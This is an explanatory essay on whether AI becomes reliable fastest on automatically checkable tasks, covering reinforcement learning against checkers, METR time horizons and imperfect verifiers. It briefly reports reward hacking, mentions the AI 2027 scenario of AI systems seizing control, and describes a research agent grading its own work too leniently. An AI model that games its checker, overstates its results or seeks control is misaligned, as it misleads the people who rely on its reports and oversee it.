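# Verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks: does AI become reliable fastest where its work can be checked?

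## What verifiable tasks are and how AI reliability is measured

AI systems built on large language models have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Many researchers infer a general rule that AI becomes reliable first where people can easily check its work, while tasks that depend on judgment lag behind, perhaps by years.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI progresses rapidly on verifiable tasks, possibly past the ability of top experts, but lags on creative and strategic work, where it must depend on the "neural net magic of generalization". Whether he is right was still an open question in late 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements for METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's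 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check objectively, quickly and with little effort, usually by running a program. A hard-to-verify task, such as choosing a research direction, is one whose result takes a lot of time or effort to check, or whose success people dispute. The checker is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a suite of software tests, an answer key, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows), a person, or another model.

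### Asymmetry of verification

The usual starting point is the AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, in which he observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes many trial placements to solve, but a finished one can be checked quickly by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks lack this advantage. Checking every statement in an essay full of factual claims can take longer than writing it, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes the same work as adding them.

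The website example is a little generous. A layperson who posts a photograph has checked what the site visibly does, and has learned nothing about whether it leaks passwords or collapses under a million users. Easy checks often cover only part of what a task was for, and the five conditions on which Wei makes trainability depend leave room for that:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
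- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** the checker can handle many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded reward:** the checker can rank solutions as better and worse, beyond passing or failing them.

Sudoku meets the first four conditions. The essay meets hardly any, because fact-checking takes hours and readers who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the essay is good. Most AI benchmarks do not meet the condition of graded reward, but Wei argues that averaging many pass-or-fail verdicts gives a continuous score.

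He derives "verifier's law" from these conditions: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps, each with a strong signal about what worked.

"Proportional" is imprecise here, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without a check that is agreed, fast, scalable and low-noise. This weakens the evidence considerably, because researchers have had few well-known tests that could show whether AI was improving at hard-to-verify work. The law does not imply that AI must fail at such work, and a system that has "solved" a benchmark will not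 necessarily succeed every time.

Verifiability also depends partly on the checks people build. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written test cases with good coverage, checking any further solution takes seconds. An answer key does the same for a competition mathematics problem. The solver's ability matters too. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, successive OpenAI models tried to reproduce an experiment in code. Almost every attempt failed a pass-or-fail check until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5, three years earlier. A trainer in 2023 with only the pass-or-fail check would have had almost no successes to reinforce.

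### Why some tasks are hard to verify

"Hard-to-verify" tasks have little in common except that each breaks at least one of Wei's conditions. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, warns against confusing "easy to verify" with "has a definite answer". A poem that must satisfy strict formal constraints has no single right answer, but a reader can check the constraints in moments. Whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. Some tasks, like this one, are hard to verify only because checking is expensive, and a company that wants the answers badly enough can pay for the experiments.

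Money helps less when the obstacle is time. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test on a general population. Researchers can measure something quicker, such as blood pressure after a month, but the results are noisier.

Other tasks are hard to verify because people do not agree on, or do not know, what success would be. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task more "fuzzy" the harder it is to evaluate, and distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals whose achievement is hard to confirm. The essay *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, part of a dispute over whether checking is generally easier than doing, gives an everyday example of an unclear goal. Its author cannot tell whether a particular fridge is the best one by his own long-term values. Even a purported proof would not help, because he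 does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones.

Work that rests on taste can still be easy to check. Cunningham (2025) argues in *LLM verification* that checking is easy where human judgment is itself the ground truth and hard where the ground truth is out in the world. By that distinction, it is easy to check whether readers find a paragraph clear, since one can ask some readers or use a model that predicts their answers well. Checking is harder when readers disagree, or when their first impression differs from what they would think after a week.

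Reliability is hard to measure for one-off decisions. A laboratory chooses a research direction once and never sees what the alternatives would have produced, so a good outcome may be luck. Suppose one adviser picks the better of two directions 60% of the time and another guesses. By ordinary statistical standards, telling them apart takes roughly 150 decisions, each with a known right answer, and few researchers make that many in a career.

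Some tasks are easy to check only while the producer is honest. A reviewer who is good at catching accidental bugs may still miss a security hole that somebody deliberately placed where reviewers seldom look. Having a second party hunt for the flaw partly solves this, because confirming that a reported hole is real is much easier than finding it. But a checker that worked well on ordinary attempts can fail once training has pushed a model hard toward passing it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the checker without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

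### Checks during training and checks during use

Whether a task counts as verifiable also depends on who is checking and when. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training adjusts it toward those that an automatic checker accepts. The developer typically has an answer key or hidden tests that the model never sees. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls this privileged information and points out that without it, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, whereas a program with the key only has to compare two expressions. The same mathematics problem is therefore verifiable for the developer during training but hard to verify for the user, who has to rely on what the model learned.

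Other tasks can still be checked while the model works on them. A programmer can supply tests with the request, and a proof assistant can check the proof of a new theorem. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) notes that users can click on a web address to see whether the model invented it. An agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, can then generate and check answers until one passes. Google's AlphaEvolve applies this approach to single unsolved problems, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Because the goal is to solve that one problem, AlphaEvolve doesn't have to learn a skill that transfers to others.

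Much practical work falls between these cases. A model with no tests can split a job into parts, some of which have strong checks, or write its own tests from the instructions. Kim calls such tests weak checks because they may disagree with the true standard. With a weak check, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong when the task is harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. If the model is right half the time, about 91% of the accepted answers are right, and further retries do not raise that figure. If the model is right only one time in ten, the figure falls to about 53%.

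### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes to a task. Researchers capture part of the difference with two statistics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A model that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt.

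An average score can hide whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. Suppose two models each score 50% on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the others, so its pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts) and pass^8 (success in all eight) are both 50%. The other has an even chance on every task, so its pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. If a good check is available at run time, the second model is far more useful, because a user can run it eight times and keep an attempt that passes. Without a check, most people would prefer the first, because they can learn to avoid the tasks it fails. OpenAI used many attempts in this way when its o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a famously difficult benchmark. Toner reports that OpenAI made 1,024 attempts per problem and did not disclose how it chose among them.

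Repeated success is only one part of being dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same behavior on repeated runs | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task |
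| Robustness | Stable performance when wording, tools or data formats change | Accuracy on rephrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals |
| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches actual success | Gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Limited harm when the agent does fail | Frequency of rule violations and their severity |

On the consistency measure, a model with a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.64. A model that always fails scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Safety needs separate treatment because an average success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted customer database as one failure each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evaluators should examine all of an agent's actions as well as its final result.

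How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose output a person approves, but unacceptable working alone.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task several times, fits a curve of the model's success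 rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed, and a model often finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

A 50% horizon of two hours describes a model's average success rate across two-hour tasks, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

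A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's standard curve has the form ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers fitted to each model. The 2025 paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the 90% horizon is about 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have a horizon of about two hours at 80%, 47 minutes at 90% and three minutes at 99%.

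The last two figures are extrapolations. METR (2026) explains that its two-parameter curve does not fit the top of the range separately. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty; if 2% were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

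A 50% horizon shows how hard a task can be before a model is no longer worth trying, which is useful for tracking progress and for work where an easy check catches the failures. A 90% horizon is closer to what a manager wants to know before handing over work without inspecting it, though even 90% may be too low. According to METR's note, some tasks that are both reliability-critical and hard to verify are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The delay between the two horizons may not be long, however. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher rates. If that holds, models will reach 90% success at a given task length about 3.7 doublings after they reach 50%, or about 15 months later at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives.

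That estimate applies to the kind of task METR can score. Nearly all the tasks behind the standard plot are checked automatically, so it mainly measures progress on verifiable work. In its note, METR adds that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a test must be more realistic than AI companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks, which are less messy than real work.

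How much AI's unreliability matters depends on which future one expects. Nguyen and Fithian contrast two 2025 publications with starkly different views of AI progress. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and seize control within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts change over decades because dependable use spreads slowly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In a fast takeover scenario, the most important work is AI research, much of which is code with measurable results, so automatic checks can make up for a good deal of unreliability. If AI spreads slowly, the important work is in places like hospitals, courts and offices, where checks are often slow or disputed and a model has to be right without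 them. *AI 2027* also forecasts that models will become good at verifying more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work. If they don't, the fast scenario would have to depend on the part of AI research that a program can grade.

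## How training against an automatic checker raises reliability

Training an AI system against an automatic checker can make it more reliable, and so can having it retry during use until an attempt passes the checker. Training helps less as the model's success rate nears 100%, and the gains from retrying are limited by the checker's accuracy.

### One step of training

RLVR starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step of training works as follows:

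1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The third step produces a number called the advantage for each attempt:

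advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantage is larger in size for rarer results, so a pass gets +2.65 if it is the only one in eight, but +0.38 if seven attempts pass.

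Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. The program therefore raises the probability of all the tokens in a passing attempt, even those in mistaken steps that didn't spoil the answer, and lowers the probability of all the tokens in a failing attempt, even those in correct steps. Over many attempts, the steps that tend to lead to passes become more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO also limits how much one training update can change the model and penalizes divergence from a reference copy.

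At each step of DeepSeek's training run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek used simple rules to check mathematical answers against a key and programs against test cases. It did not use a neural network to judge these tasks because of the risk of reward hacking. The model's first-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although this training included no worked solutions.

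### Which problems teach the model

The model learns only from differences in reward within a group, so a problem has no effect on it when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass. In either case, every reward equals the mean (0 if they fail, 1 if they pass), so each advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a synthetic task that the base model never solved. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, even after about five times more training for two of them. All four succeeded on an easier version of the task, which the base model solved about 20% of the time.

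The training signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, an even split gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a pass and a failure to compare, a two-to-six split gives 12, and a one-to-seven split gives 7. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass-or-fail rewards have variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this variance sets the size of the training update in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the size follows the square root, √(p(1 − p)), which also peaks at p = 0.5 but falls more gently on either side.

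| Success rate on a problem | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts. Developers therefore try to choose problems of middling difficulty. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a similar filter beat ordinary GRPO with fewer than half as many updates.

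Training can raise reliability only so far, because a group of attempts that all pass provides no training signal. If a model passes all eight attempts at a problem 90% of the time, then 90% of its training groups on that problem have no effect. The method works well for turning a problem the model solves half the time into one it usually solves. It is much slower at removing the last few failures, which matter most when nobody will inspect the work.

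Developers can partly get around this by making easy problems harder. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes starting the model partway through an attempt that is likely to fail. The model succeeds less often from there, so the group again contains both successes and failures, and the model gets better at recovering from its own mistakes. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) similarly uses partial attempts to steer groups toward a 50% pass rate.

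### New ability or a better first attempt

Researchers agree that RLVR improves first attempts. *iCoder-27B* (2026), for example, reports that a coding model's average first-attempt success rate rose from 45.8% to 54.3% during RLVR. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned to solve new problems or has only become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint suggesting greater consistency. It found that reinforcement learning made the answer that a majority of attempts agreed on more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right.

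Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models with and without RLVR training, starting from base models for mathematics and from models already trained to follow instructions for programming and visual reasoning. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem and counted a problem as solvable if any attempt passed. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models without RLVR caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the first-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts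 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may get a correct number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the base model had rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones.

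On this reading, RLVR is chiefly a reliability method. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90%. Before training, the model already had a 94% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts, so its capability had little room to grow. But the chance that all eight attempts succeed rises from less than 0.01% to 43%. This would explain why reliability might come first where automatic checks exist, even if the underlying ability came from pretraining. A base model may also write an excellent research plan one time in fifty, but no program can identify that plan so that training can reinforce it.

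However, RLVR has so far closed only part of the gap between a model's first attempt and its best of many. Across the training methods that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's first attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's best of 256 attempts.

Training may also make a model more consistently wrong on some problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On 2–3% of problems, training had made the model repeatedly give the same wrong answer. A user who compared several answers to such a problem might mistake their agreement for reliability.

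The claim that RLVR shrinks the range of solvable problems has held up less well. Yang re-tested nine public RLVR models for statistical evidence that each did better than its base model when given few attempts at a problem and worse when given many. Only one met that standard, and only narrowly. Limits on answer length had also distorted comparisons. Under one common limit, a base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts, which the checker scored as failures. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model when given many attempts, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

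The same data still support the view that training raised reliability. The four models gained between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points over their base models on the first attempt. With 128 attempts, they scored between 2.1 points below and 0.8 points above those models. Whether or not the curves cross, nearly all the improvement was in early attempts.

### Evidence for new abilities

The clearest counterexample is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game, so that a model could not have seen solutions during its earlier training. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help, as expected, because when every attempt in a group fails, all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

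They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training on partial credit alone also stalled, with almost no fully correct programs, but it improved the model enough for pass-or-fail training to work. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 further steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A developer who had stopped after 400 of these steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

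This seems to be more than sharpening, because zero successes in 12,800 attempts suggests an average success rate of at most about one in 4,000, far too low for retrying to be practical. But the result depended on patience and on a checker that could grade partial success, one of Wei's five conditions. The puzzles also came from a narrow family with one key strategy to discover.

Even ordinary training adds some abilities that averages can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracks problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Further training worsened this balance. On two difficult benchmarks, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 raised the first-attempt success rate only from 37.3% to 37.7%,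 while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised its 256-attempt score above the base model's. The model could learn from these problems because the training penalized failures directly instead of comparing them with the group average. So GRPO and similar methods get no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, but other kinds of reinforcement learning can use those failures, at least by making the model try something else.

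Training can work better still with help from a stronger teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few of the teacher's worked solutions for problems at the edge of the models' ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher probably supplied much of the new ability, and the checker helped make it reliable.

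Reinforcement learning may benefit agents differently because they can gather information while they work. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on its hardest category of tasks, a trained agent did slightly worse than its base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but about 4 points better with many attempts. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and it means reinforcement learning can raise capability while somewhat reducing reliability.

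Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills that it has only used separately. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR teaches a model to combine smaller tasks it can already solve into new chains of reasoning. But in the experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to combine skills only if earlier training had included some examples of combining them. Without such examples, the model made no progress, even though it had each separate skill.

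The sharpening view still guides practical decisions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training models, describes a test in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RLVR model solved 19. The developers therefore cancelled a planned longer run. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the developers had not tried the recipes for prolonged training that other researchers credit with new abilities. One such recipe, ProRL, produced one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models that fell behind in Yang's test when models were allowed many attempts, so more training steps are not enough on their own.

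Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to improve reliability on problems the model can already solve some of the time. It can also create new abilities when partial credit, a teacher's example or other help leads the model to its first successes. Most of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, trained largely on mathematics. It is therefore weak evidence about how much the larger and more varied training runs of leading companies improve existing abilities and how much they create new ones.

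### Retrying until a check passes

A checker available during use can raise reliability without further training. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent, and the checker is perfect. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the user gets a correct result about 97% of the time. Ten attempts would give 99.9%. If the attempts are not independent and the model repeats the same wrong answer each time, more attempts don't help.

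RLVR can therefore make retrying less effective. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, Yuan and colleagues found that one standard form of RLVR reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, although RLVR improved first attempts. A user with a perfect checker and ample computing power might do better with the base model. Most users have neither, so the improved first attempt matters more to them.

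Few checkers are perfect, though. Suppose a checker accepts all good work but also accepts a share f of bad work. A model that is right with probability p will produce good, accepted work with probability p and bad, accepted work with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that a piece of accepted work is right is therefore:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the checker accepts one in five bad attempts (f = 0.2) and the model is right half the time, accepted work is right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If the model is right only one time in ten, that probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or 36%, so most accepted work is wrong.

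More attempts do not change either figure. With p = 0.1, a single attempt gives the user a right answer 10% of the time, a wrong but accepted answer 18% of the time, and nothing otherwise. After up to five attempts, the user has a right answer 29% of the time and a wrong one 52% of the time. Retrying has replaced "no answer" with answers of the same poor quality. To improve them, somebody has to raise p by training or lower f with a better checker:

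| Model is right | f = 20% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 98% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 50% of the time | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% of the time | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% of the time | 5% | 17% | 50% |

A checker multiplies the odds that work is right by 1/f, where f is the share of bad attempts it accepts. To reach the 98% that METR considers necessary for some critical work, a model that is right half the time needs a checker that accepts at most 2% of bad attempts. Harder tasks need much better checkers. If the model is right only one time in ten, the checker can accept at most about 0.2% of bad attempts.

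Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the effect in real code. They took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger sets of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. Even with unlimited retries, some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model. Proof assistants are an exception because they reject invalid proofs, so extra attempts take only time and money.

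Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and on such a mixture retrying can make accepted work less accurate. Take 100 tasks that the model gets right half the time and 100 that it gets right one time in ten, with f = 0.2. After one attempt at each, the checker accepts about 88 results, of which 60 (68%) are right. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted result, only about 119 of the 200 (60%) are right, because the results accepted on later attempts come mostly from the hard tasks. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For a weak model whose bugs did more harm than its correct programs did good, the best number could be zero.

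The share f also depends on the model being checked. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong outputs pass a fixed check more often, presumably because their mistakes are subtler. Their accepted work can still be better overall. A model that is right 90% of the time with f = 0.4 produces accepted work that is 96% right, compared with 83% for one that is right half the time with f = 0.2. But the checker improves the stronger model's work less than a user would expect from the older model's f, so developers need to measure f again for each new model. Adding AI judges does not necessarily help, since judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

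## The case that judgment will lag for years

Most judgment can't be checked automatically, so RLVR cannot train it directly. The case that judgment will lag for years draws on four arguments, any of which could fail without affecting the others. Andrej Karpathy's argument is about how models acquire skills, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's is about how often they can practice, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee's is about what they practice on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even capable models are too unreliable for important work. Not everyone who makes one of these arguments expects the lag to last for years.

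### Skills without a checker

Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* (2025) that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether a programmer could specify it as fixed steps, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he thinks the best question is whether a model can "practice" the job, meaning it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each.

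A skill that fails this test can still improve through generalization, when training on checkable tasks happens to improve it too, or through imitation of people. Karpathy calls imitation "weaker" and says "fingers crossed" about generalization. He therefore describes progress as "jagged", or uneven. He sets no upper limit on what models can learn and gives no dates. His argument implies that the gap will persist in 2027 and 2028 wherever developers have neither built a checker nor found enough good examples to imitate.

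*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In a recent test, Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently, but scored 2 out of 6 on one paper and 1 out of 6 on the other. It settled on hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, and judged its own work too leniently.

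Two projects are a small sample, and the graders were comparing the AI's work with their own. A single round of tests also cannot show that the gap is growing, and the lack of a checker is not the only possible explanation. In a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. A program can measure that gain, so the models struggled even though their results were checkable.

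Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replies most directly to Karpathy. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he said that training on verifiable tasks already improves unverifiable ones substantially. He compared this with early language models. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of fiction, did not generalize well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do tasks it was not specifically trained for, such as roughly estimating house prices from floor areas. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as companies move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

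The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks because the internet contains plenty of writing about strategy and taste, so GPT-2 was trained on those subjects directly. If companies add only tasks with automatic checkers, even a very broad collection of tasks will leave those subjects out.

Amodei was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", which concerned unverifiable tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" of a reliable path to these abilities, and he thinks the country of geniuses is only a few years away. But he expected AI to do coding from end to end within one or two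 years, so judgment could lag coding by several years without proving his ten-year forecast wrong.

Karpathy's argument would be weakened if models trained only on checkable tasks improved as fast at choosing research directions as at coding. A controlled experiment would be better evidence of this than METR's tests of judgment, which can show whether commercial models are improving but not why, because companies also train those models on human examples and ratings.

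### Work that cannot be replayed

By June 2026, AI had improved much more slowly at computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs, than at coding, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. This doesn't fit a simple rule that AI improves fastest at whatever people can check, because it is easy to see whether, for example, an online order went through.

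Patel's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that they can reset and that responds the same way each time. For coding, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a feature missing, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Patel acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in early training. Karpathy's conditions also include restarts and efficient repetition, so Patel mainly separates these from whether anyone can check the result.

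Repetition matters because models learn little from each attempt. Patel says they are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training. DeepSeek's training run used about 5.3 million attempts. An AI law firm that tried 1,000 cases a year would need 5,300 years to reach that number. It also could not try the same case twice, so GRPO would have no second attempt to compare with the first. Patel makes the same point about building a business or winning an election, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed.

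AI companies are betting that models won't need to practice these jobs, because enough varied practice in simulators will teach them to plan, recover from mistakes and learn an unfamiliar job as they go. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context window, the text it can draw on at one time. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether this would work. His evidence that it wouldn't is thin. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse when used with long ones, and admits he may be reading too much into it.

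Patel himself does not expect a long lag. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, further training would build the week's lessons permanently into the model. One method trains the model to match, without its record of the week, the predictions it made when it had that record. This method needs no automatic checker. If this works, the lag could begin to shrink within about a year.

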